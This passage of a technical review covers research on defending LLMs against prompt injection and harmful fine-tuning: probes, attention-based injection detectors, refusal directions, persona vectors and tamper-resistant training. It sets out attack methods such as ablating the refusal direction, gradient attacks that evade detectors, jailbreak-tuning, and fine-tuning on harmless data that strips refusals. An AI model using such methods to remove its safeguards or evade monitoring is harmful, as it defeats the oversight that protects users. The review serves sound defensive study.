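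These findings are compatible. Ye and colleagues measured the tokens of the passage, in cases where its style conflicted with its markers. Yu and colleagues measured the end of the prompt, after the model had processed the whole message. Nothing in their prompts misrepresented the command's role. An email assistant might therefore represent an ordinary request in an email as material to summarise, but still mistake a request that imitates its user for one from the user.

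Confusion about the source cannot explain every successful injection. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 steps at which a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did not defend against it.

### Changing the activations

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the layers where an intervention could stop an attack. They gave each model the role of a company's customer service agent, and a user tried to make it abandon that role. When a model complied, they reran it and replaced the last prompt token's activations in one layer with the average from runs where the model had resisted.

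In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect an attack with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. But replacing the activations had little effect up to layer 18, while at layer 24 it stopped the attack about 90% of the time. Across the five models, replacing activations at each model's best layer stopped the attack 77–92% of the time. Changing only eight of Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions stopped it 81% of the time.

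The effect was much less reliable outside this set-up. The success rate was about 12% on two public collections of varied attacks and 66–70% on two others with more uniform wording. For indirect injections on 300 topics, the best rate was 43.3%, no better than a random change of the same size. In a smaller pilot with indirect injections, activations taken from direct attacks worked 95.5% of the time, so the result depends heavily on which runs are averaged. Wen and colleagues also found weaker effects in agents and in models that reason step by step, which limits how far their results apply to an email assistant.

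Yu and colleagues tested agents on the AgentDojo tasks. They computed a direction in the model's activations from runs where the agent was hijacked and runs where it resisted, then reduced the activations along that direction whenever they exceeded their normal level. In 96 attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 31% when they made this change just before the agent's next action, and to 28% when they made it at the injected text. Making the change at a random position had almost no effect.

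However, the direction that separated commands from data in the controlled test barely affected attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the success rate stayed near 35%. A direction computed from other Slack attacks lowered it to 21%. Directions learned from one source of text generally worked poorly on another. Adaptive attacks on a Llama model succeeded 26.3% of the time without the intervention and 27.4% with it.

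The first direction also probably represents more than role. Yu and colleagues took two user requests, one that needed a weather tool and one that needed a calculator, and copied the component along this direction from one to the other. In the later layers, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of cases. Both requests came from the user, so a component that contained only role should have been the same in both. The direction must also carry information about the tool, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate role.

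### Detectors based on internal activity

A transformer uses attention heads to pass information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and these weights add up to 1. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that, in some heads, much of the last token's weight falls on the original instruction in a normal prompt but shifts to the injected instruction during an attack. The shift was larger for kinds of attack that succeeded more often. This pattern fits Wang and colleagues' description of injection as a competition for attention. However, the correlation does not establish that the shift causes the model to follow the injected instruction.

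Attention Tracker turns the pattern into a detector. It adds up the weight that each selected head gives to the instruction, then averages over the heads:

FS = (1/|H|) Σ Attnʰ(I)

H is the set of selected heads and I is the instruction. An input counts as an attack if its score FS is below a threshold. To select the heads, Hung and colleagues used 30 harmless sentences, each with and without a simple injection. They kept a head only if its average weight on the instruction without the injection, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average with the injection, plus four standard deviations.

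*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that looks for signs of an instruction in the outside text. It runs this text through a model without the user's request and applies a linear classifier to the last token's activations at one layer. The researchers trained the classifier on 20,000 examples, half of them with planted instructions. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduces TaskTracker, which records the activations first after the user's request alone and again after the request and the outside text. A classifier then uses the difference to detect whether the model's task has changed.

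All three detectors did well in their developers' tests but worse in at least one later test by other researchers. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports the later test of Attention Tracker.

| Detector | Developers' result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | AUROC up to 10% better than existing detectors | AUROC of 0.97 on short prompts, but 0.57 on AgentDojo and 0.72 and 0.89 on two other agent datasets (Kawasaki and Lee) |
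| PIShield | 0.5% false alarms, 1.4% of attacks missed | AUROC of 0.64 and 0.82 for successful attacks on two models (Gupta and Tembey) |
| TaskTracker | AUROC above 0.99 on six models | 27% false alarms, 32% of attacks missed (Zou and colleagues) |

The later results have weaknesses too. Kawasaki and Lee's AgentDojo result comes from only 51 examples, Gupta and Tembey changed the input format that PIShield was designed for, and Zou and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method. Still, a plausible reason for Attention Tracker's failure on AgentDojo is that it ignores heads that give more weight to the user's instruction under attack. In one Qwen model, about 42% of heads did this in AgentDojo tasks. Kawasaki and Lee's variant uses every head and reached an AUROC of 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on other AgentDojo examples, but at most 0.65 when trained on other datasets.

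Detecting an injection is also different from predicting whether it will succeed. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared successful and failed attacks with the same harmless inputs. On a Qwen model, PIShield's AUROC was 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones, while Attention Tracker's was 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones. A likely reason for PIShield's result is that an obvious injection is easy both for PIShield to detect and for the model to resist. They also cite *BASIS* (2026), in which a probe detected injections perfectly but predicted which ones would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.71. A probe trained on the outcomes reached 0.95.

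High scores can also come from flaws in the test data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes a classifier that used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool result, and none of the model's activations. It still scored 0.91–0.98 on the standard test because injections arrived at predictable points and made the text longer. When the researchers compared each attack with the same moment in a clean run, ordinary probes raised a false alarm on a median of 80% of the clean moments. They also raised false alarms on 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

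Adding such examples to the training data reduced these false alarms to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications missing from the training data, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the new probe caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the ordinary probe caught 95%. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, so false alarms matter in practice because each one can trigger a slower second check.

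Few studies have tested attackers who target the detector, and their results conflict. Zou and colleagues used gradients to search for injections that would both control the main model and evade PIShield, and the detector missed at most 2%. Wen and colleagues ran a similar attack on a probe at their best layer. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the share of attacks the probe caught fell from 100% to 48%. Zou and colleagues suggest that evading the detector conflicts with controlling the model. That is possible, but their search ran for only 100 steps, and gradient attacks often fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. PIShield's good result therefore needs to be confirmed against stronger attacks.

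### Refusals and the first few tokens

For fine-tuning, the main internal evidence concerns how models refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models' predictions for each token of a harmful answer before and after safety training. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens.

The researchers then changed the start of the model's output instead of its activations. The version of Llama 2 7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answer with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Most of the apparent effect of safety training can therefore come from making a refusal the most likely opening. The safety-trained version almost never complied on its own, but it gave harmful answers in 42.1%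 of cases when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

Harmful fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of the model's answers most. Once an answer no longer opens with a refusal, little remains to stop the model from continuing, which explains why a handful of training examples can do so much damage. The finding later led to a fine-tuning loss that limits how much training can change those tokens.

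Refusal training can be made deeper. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the model on answers that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal. After this training, starting the model's answer with five harmful tokens produced a harmful answer in only 2.8% of cases.

### Directions for refusal and character

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed a direction from its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Editing the weights removed the direction permanently, with little effect on most tests of general ability.

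The title overstates the result somewhat. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it had its standard safety prompt. Its ability to refuse therefore did not depend on that direction alone. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found several independent directions that affect refusal.

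Recognising harm also appears to be separate from refusing. In their experiments on refusals after ordinary fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues also used probes, which could still identify harmful requests after the models had begun to answer them. Fine-tuning had weakened the link between recognition and refusal in these models, but they still recognised harm.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI also looked for an internal cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad examples to find those that had become more active. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

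Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions reduced their bad behaviour. Such causal evidence from a large commercial model is rare in this field. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still showed no misalignment on the usual test questions. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour, but this repair may not be permanent, since later work produced repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

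*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes a program that finds a vector for a trait such as "evil" without a sparse autoencoder. The program writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, then subtracts the average activations of the discouraged answers from those of the encouraged ones. The researchers tested this on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Across many fine-tuned versions, movement along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model later showed (r = 0.76–0.97).

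Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait but could also reduce general ability. Adding it during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards limited the trait with less damage to general ability. This works because the added vector already pushes the model towards the bad examples, so fitting them requires less change to the weights in that direction.

### Are the protections thin layers?

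One possible explanation for all these results is that refusal training and injection training each change the model only superficially and leave its old behaviour in place. The evidence for this is fairly strong for refusals. A few opening tokens or the removal of one direction can bring back harmful answers without training the model to write them, and probes can still detect harm after refusals have weakened. But Llama 2's refusals with its safety prompt, and the success of training on interrupted harmful answers, suggest that the change is sometimes deeper. Most of these interventions used open-weight models that are now old.

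The explanation only partly fits emergent misalignment. The toxic persona feature activates on characters portrayed in ordinary text, so fine-tuning probably strengthens something the model learned in pretraining. However, the bad behaviour goes well beyond that of a model that has only stopped refusing harmful requests.

Resistance to prompt injection differs from refusal of harmful requests. A model that refuses to write phishing emails could in principle lose the ability to write them, but an email assistant must keep following instructions, because its user gives them. Training against injection therefore has to teach the model which source's instructions to follow. Even when that training has taken full effect, it can fail because the model confuses the sources.

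Evidence from models without instruction training is also mixed. Wen and colleagues report that attacks are already detectable in these models and that instruction training mainly suppresses compliance, as the thin-layer explanation would predict. Yu and colleagues could identify a command's role in a Qwen base model with an AUROC of 0.91. But Zou and colleagues found no layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B that worked well for PIShield. The studies used different models and looked for different things, so they do not settle how much information about attacks and command roles is present before instruction training.

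A direct test would look for a small internal change that makes a model trained to resist injection, such as Meta-SecAlign or SecOPD, obey many kinds of injection again without harming its other abilities. Yu and colleagues came closest. They copied the activations from hijacked runs into runs in which the agent had resisted, and 65.4% of the attacks then succeeded. But they used a general-purpose model and copied everything in those activations, including the details of the attacker's task.

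## Experiments in making weights resist harmful fine-tuning

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model chooses the training data, the step size and the number of steps, and can restart from the original copy if an attempt fails. Refusals are easy to remove because they often depend on the first few tokens of an answer or on a single direction in the activations.

An attacker usually wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can try to prevent the harmfulness or remove the capability. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) sorts fifteen defences on this basis. Anchoring defences try to make training on harmful data ineffective, so the model keeps refusing. Self-destruction defences let the harmful training proceed but make it ruin the model's general abilities. If someone retrained the email assistant to write phishing emails and the defence worked, an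 anchored model would refuse and a self-destructing one would produce gibberish.

### Four ways to train for a future attack

All fifteen defences start from an ordinary alignment loss, L_align = L_s + L_c. The safety part L_s is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the capability part L_c is low when it handles harmless ones well. The defences differ in how they represent the future attacker, and Zloczower and colleagues reduce them to four templates.

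Vaccine trains the model to stay safe under the worst small disturbance δ from an allowed set Δ:

L(θ) = max_{δ∈Δ} L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ)

The constant λ sets how much the added term counts. The disturbance can apply to the weights, as the formula has it, or to the activations, as in Vaccine. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, describe the procedure. At each attention layer, the software computes the gradient g of the safety loss with respect to the activations h, then adds a shift of fixed length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

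h̃ = h + ρg/‖g‖

The model has to learn to refuse despite the shift in its activations. This training is meant to make it also refuse after harmful fine-tuning has shifted them.

RepNoise instead tries to remove the information that an attacker would build on:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ)

L_h is the loss on harmful answers, so subtracting it rewards the model for predicting them badly. R_purge measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, so lowering it makes those activations more like noise. The constants α and β set the strength of the two terms.

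A look-ahead defence simulates an attack during training and judges the weights θ′ that the attack produces:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), with θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

Booster simulates one harmful training step, and its penalty R is the amount by which that step lowers the harmful loss. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates longer attacks of several kinds and trains the model to still prefer refusals afterwards. CTRAP uses the same template to make the model self-destruct. It simulates one harmful step and trains the model so that, after such a step, it answers ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

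SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, uses a coupling term and no simulated attack:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ), where for SEAM L_couple ∝ (g_h · g_c) / (‖g_h‖‖g_c‖)

Here g_h is the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c is the gradient of the loss on harmless data. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, and SEAM's training pushes it below zero. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the cosine is −0.5. An attack step of size 0.1 then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.05, so each step towards harmful answers also makes the model worse on harmless data. SEAM also raises the harmful loss in advance, which forces the attacker to take more steps.

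Minimising the cosine exactly would require the matrix H of second derivatives, which is far too large to compute for billions of weights. Wang and colleagues only need its product with certain directions v, which they estimate from gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

### A flat stretch and a longer run

A look-ahead defence can pass a short test and fail a longer one. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is 0 at release, and the harmful loss is 3 − w until it reaches zero at w = 3. The slope is −1, so with a step size of 0.1 each attack step raises w by 0.1.

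The defender simulates one harmful step of length 0.5, which lowers the loss by 0.5. To shrink that drop, the defender reshapes the curve near the released weight:

L_h(w) = 3 − 0.1w for 0 ≤ w < 0.5
L_h(w) = 3.45 − w for 0.5 ≤ w ≤ 3.45

The same simulated step now lowers the loss by only 0.05. A real attacker also moves more slowly at first, by 0.01 per step.

| Attack steps | Harmful loss, undefended | Harmful loss, defended |
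|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 2.97 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 2.95 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 1.95 |
| 80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A test that stopped after 30 steps would show almost complete protection. Fifty more steps remove it, because the defender's penalty did not cover the curve beyond 0.5. The attack could be faster still with AdamW, the optimiser that Wang and colleagues and Zloczower and colleagues both used for attacks. AdamW divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so it would cross this flat stretch in about five steps, although noise between batches makes real training less regular.

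Zloczower and colleagues present the flat stretch as one possible mechanism and don't claim that every anchoring defence produces it. TAR's training for refusals, for instance, need not flatten the harmful loss. More generally, they argue that each template protects only a limited region of weights or only against a short simulated attack, and that nothing enforces the protection once the attacker moves the weights elsewhere. Similarly, SEAM's gradients are opposed at the released weights, but further training can change the angle between them.

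### The developers' own tests

*Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, reports that the method lowered a Llama 2 chat model's scores by at most 0.02 on any of five common capability benchmarks. RepNoise did not change how safe the model was before fine-tuning, so a developer would still need ordinary safety training.

TAR was tested more broadly than most methods. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes up to 26 attackers with different budgets, data and training settings, many of which were not used in TAR's training. The researchers added some of them after finding attacks that broke earlier versions. This is good practice, but it means the final version had probably been adjusted to resist some of the attacks used to test it.

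Akram and colleagues combined Vaccine and Booster in September 2026. Their method computes the safety gradient g_s under Vaccine's shifted activations and adds Booster's correction:

g_final = g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

The harmful gradient is g_h at the current weights and g̃_h after the simulated step. Each training step takes about four times as much computation as in ordinary alignment, but the developer does this training only once. After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, a Llama 2 model with the combined defence had the lowest score from OpenAI's moderation classifier, 0.315, while a model with Booster alone refused most often, in 50% of cases. Akram and colleagues suggest that Vaccine mainly makes the content milder and Booster mainly preserves refusals. They rightly call the trade-off an observed pattern, not an established effect, because the test had ten prompts and one run per method,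 so one answer changes the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

The SEAM paper reports the most impressive results for its own method. Wang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B with 1,000 harmful examples over 250 steps and repeated each attack 20 times. They measured capability as average accuracy on four benchmarks, where guessing would score roughly 25%.

| Attack step size | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, undefended | Capability, SEAM |
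|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

Weak attacks left the model safe and moderately capable, while strong ones made it output strings of disconnected words. The damage was also hard to repair, as fifty passes through 10,000 examples raised a destroyed model's capability from 24.5% to 25.8% at best.

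The protected model still learned from harmless fine-tuning. It classified sentiment and news about as well as the original, though it scored slightly lower in school mathematics (17.3% against 18.8%). In an over-refusal test before any fine-tuning, it refused 16% of safe requests, compared with 24% for the original. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the protected model's harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the original, and both models kept almost all their capability. On this evidence, SEAM comes closer than the other methods to combining resistance, stability and trainability, three of the conditions that Rosati and colleagues set out.

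Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while capability stays above 30%, and they report that none of eleven attack settings on Llama 2 met both conditions. Three other results in their paper met both. An attack on Llama 3 8B produced 12.6% harmfulness at 35.5% capability, and one on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produced 17.5% at 40.4%. On Llama 2, training on categories of harm missing from SEAM's own data produced 11.7% at 49.7%. Harmfulness was still far lower than in the undefended models, but the defence is less complete than the main result suggests. SEAM also lowered Llama 3 8B's capability by about six points before any attack.

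### Changing the attack

These methods have done much worse in independent tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changes to the random seed, the training software, the step-size schedule, the prompt template or the data overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. None of these changes requires a clever attacker, and someone who downloads a model might make one by accident by using a different training program.

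Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Besides Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP, they tested three others:

- VAA finds out which safety examples a model forgets under harmful fine-tuning, then gives more weight to the group on which the model does worse while disturbing its weights.
- SAM-unlearning trains the model to unlearn harmful answers in a way that survives small changes to the weights.
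- SDD, a self-destruction method, pairs harmful requests with fluent but unrelated answers, so that later training towards harmful answers should damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

Every attack trained the model for three epochs, or passes, on 9,000 harmful examples, which took 3,375 steps. The researchers used three step sizes, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones for comparison. At 21 points in each run, they measured capability on 600 questions and harmfulness on 1,000 new requests. A judge model scored the answers to those requests from 0 to 1 by how useful they were to someone with a harmful purpose.

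Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. This count is weak evidence by itself because it includes rises as small as 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. At the largest step size, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version at 0.528. In most runs harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences also did little to delay the rise.

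Some attacks damaged the model as well. The table gives four results at the largest step size.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241, after a peak of 0.363 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack succeeded completely against Llama 2 protected with Vaccine, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. Zephyr protected with CTRAP became harmful and lost some capability, but much less than a self-destruction method is meant to remove. After the attack, Qwen3 protected with VAA did about as well as guessing on four-option questions, even though VAA is an anchoring method.

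VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general failure. Harmfulness stayed low at all three step sizes. But the defence had already cut Zephyr's capability score by more than a third, from 0.664, before any attack. Few developers would release a model that weakened, and the low harmfulness may partly reflect a model that no longer answers anything well.

The researchers ran each combination only once, with the same dataset and training objective throughout. They lengthened the attack by repeating examples rather than adding new ones, and trained for only three epochs at most, so VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer attack. They also used the capability test questions to choose the settings of four of the defences. They rebuilt the defences themselves, and adapted SAM-unlearning from forgetting biology to refusing harmful requests, so the original developers might have produced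 stronger versions.

The study did not test TAR, SEAM or any method based on RepNoise's template. Its result therefore doesn't necessarily apply to SEAM, which Wang and colleagues had attacked for up to 50,000 steps at very small step sizes. Those attacks ended in collapse or with harmfulness just under 10%. The study's 72 runs do show that resistance at one training length is poor evidence of resistance at a greater one.

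*TamperBench* (2026) searched for effective settings for each attack on each model. Defences built in before release largely failed across 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak.

SEAM has a more basic weakness, because an attacker can bypass it without training the model. Wang and colleagues found that editing the weights to remove the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done, succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the original Llama 2. Adding more varied refusals to the training reduced the success rate against SEAM to 36%. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) confirmed the problem on Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of harmful requests, the edit raised the success rate from 2% to 73% against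 SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR.

These rates count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit works. Against SEAM, ten versions chosen on separate requests still achieved a 70% success rate, so the attack does not depend on trying all 96 on each request. TAR's resistance is harder to judge because the paper gives two success rates for another set of requests, 33% in one table and 77% in another. Kuo and colleagues also trained models to resist the edit, which reduced success rates by 10–20%.

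SEAM's defence works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient, which this attack does not use. The attack succeeds because the model still has the knowledge that its refusals concealed.

### Leaving the knowledge out

To try to keep models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A keyword list picked out documents containing at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the total. The stricter filter discarded all of these, while the other used a small classifier in the last phase of pretraining to keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

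The researchers used harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set, so they also removed questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. The filtered models scored much lower on the target topics and showed no decline in other abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after pretraining. The models also still lacked the removed knowledge after ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, whereas circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, quickly stopped working. The filtered models are probably more resistant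 because an attacker has to teach them the subject.

However, the longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. That is much longer than the few minutes it can take to remove a refusal, but a well-funded group could easily do it. The models were also small by current standards and had no chat training. Multiple-choice questions do not measure whether someone could carry out an attack.

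Filtering also fails when the prompt supplies the missing facts, since the filtered models did well on the questions when given a passage that contained the answer. This matters for any model with a search tool, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage may gain little from having a model read it. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using such passages, but no combination of defences worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the answer in the prompt. Training on deliberately false biology did not help, and it often raised the models' scores on the test.

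Removing documents from the training data works much better against dangerous facts than against dangerous behaviour. A developer can remove documents about pathogens and lose little that most customers want, but can't remove the writing skill used in phishing without also making the model worse at writing sales letters.

### Testing what a determined attacker could achieve

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would get past the model's refusals and measured how dangerous it could then become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a skilled attacker with good data and a budget of millions of dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger version of gpt-oss as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

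Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. The researchers then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, with a command line. They compared both with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

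The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and lower on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3. The cybersecurity version hardly improved. It solved none of the exercises on simulated networks without hints, mostly because it managed its time and tools badly rather than because it lacked specialist knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

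OpenAI had also cut several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's pretraining data by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed nearly everything on the target topics, because half the documents on a subject probably still contain most of the important facts.

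This kind of test is more informative than counting the released model's refusals, which is a poor measure of what an attacker could turn the model into. It can still underestimate the danger. Here, the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not further pretrain the model on the biology texts missing from its original training data. They also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was.

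The conclusion applies to one model and to the attack methods of 2025, but the weights will remain available as methods improve. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually bring open-weight models to High without any single release standing out. They suggested that safe releases might then need ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and cited TAR and Booster as examples. Zloczower and colleagues' results for Booster and the retests of TAR give little reason to rely on either method.

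## Experiments in protecting fine-tuning that the provider runs

In a fine-tuning service, the provider runs the training and keeps the original weights. It can inspect the data, change how the model learns from it, and repair the finished model or refuse to release it. With an open-weight model, whoever downloads it controls every step of the retraining.

Suppose a business customer of the email assistant uploads 1,000 messages with the replies it wants, and 50 of those replies help a sender commit fraud. An employee may have planted them, or they may come from an account a criminal once took over. The provider wants the model to learn from the other 950.

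### Screening the data

The provider can run a filter model over the upload and remove every example that scores above a threshold. If the filter catches 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, it removes 45 of the 50 fraudulent replies and 19 of the 950 honest ones. The five remaining fraudulent replies may do little damage unless they plant a trigger, since Souly and colleagues found that harmless data hardly weakens the effect of examples that do. Losing the 19 honest examples also matters, because if the customer is a security company, they may well be its questions about malware, which could be the main reason it ordered a customised model.

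Filters work best on examples that are openly harmful throughout. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined harmful answers with ordinary material, such as school mathematics, in the same training example. The filter models Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma blocked far fewer of these mixed examples than of harmful examples without the ordinary material. Attacks on three open-weight models trained on the mixed data without protection succeeded 38–92% of the time. An and colleagues call this a stress test and don't claim it would fool every detector. A filter that checked each part of an example separately might do better.

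*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, showed on OpenAI's fine-tuning service that attackers can evade filters that check training examples one by one.

Some fine-tuning attacks use no harmful training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a May 2026 survey that includes original experiments, tested an attack that uses ten harmless questions and answers and exploits overfitting, the effect of training too long on too few examples. The attack cut the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 74% to 6%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 100% to 22%. No content filter would flag the data, but a provider could notice the unusual training run or limit the number of passes over it.

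### Changing how the model learns

If some fraudulent replies get past the filter, the provider can still limit what the model learns from them. An early method was to add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to the training data. Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2023 that Llama models became substantially safer when such examples made up 3% of the training data.

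In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested safety examples on a harder case, deliberately poisoned datasets in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful. The safety examples lowered the harmful score, which is the percentage of answers to malicious requests that a moderation model flags as unsafe, from 21.5% to 16.2% on average. Nearly all of that reduction came from the most heavily poisoned dataset.

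Lisa, a more elaborate version, alternates between the customer's data and safety data and keeps the weights from moving far. On mathematics data with 20% harmful examples, it lowered the harmful score from 23.9% to 5.9% in *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), but only from 77.8% to 73.2% in *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024). The *Antidote* experiment used five times as many examples and a step size ten times as large. Published scores for two defences are therefore hard to compare unless the same researchers tested both.

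Another approach uses the finding that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues designed a loss, called constrained fine-tuning, that resists changes to those tokens:

L(θ) = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜrₜ), with rₜ = log( p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / p_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here p_ref is the original model's probability for the token, and βₜ sets how strongly the loss protects position t. A token's effect on the weights is 2σ(−βₜrₜ) times its effect in ordinary fine-tuning. Training starts from the original model, so rₜ is initially 0 and this factor is 1. Suppose training raises the probability of a fraudulent reply's first token from 0.001 to 0.01, which makes rₜ about 2.3. With a β of 2, the factor falls to 0.02 and the model almost stops learning that token. A later token with the same rise but a β of 0.1 has a factor of 0.89, so the model can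 still learn most of what the customer wants.

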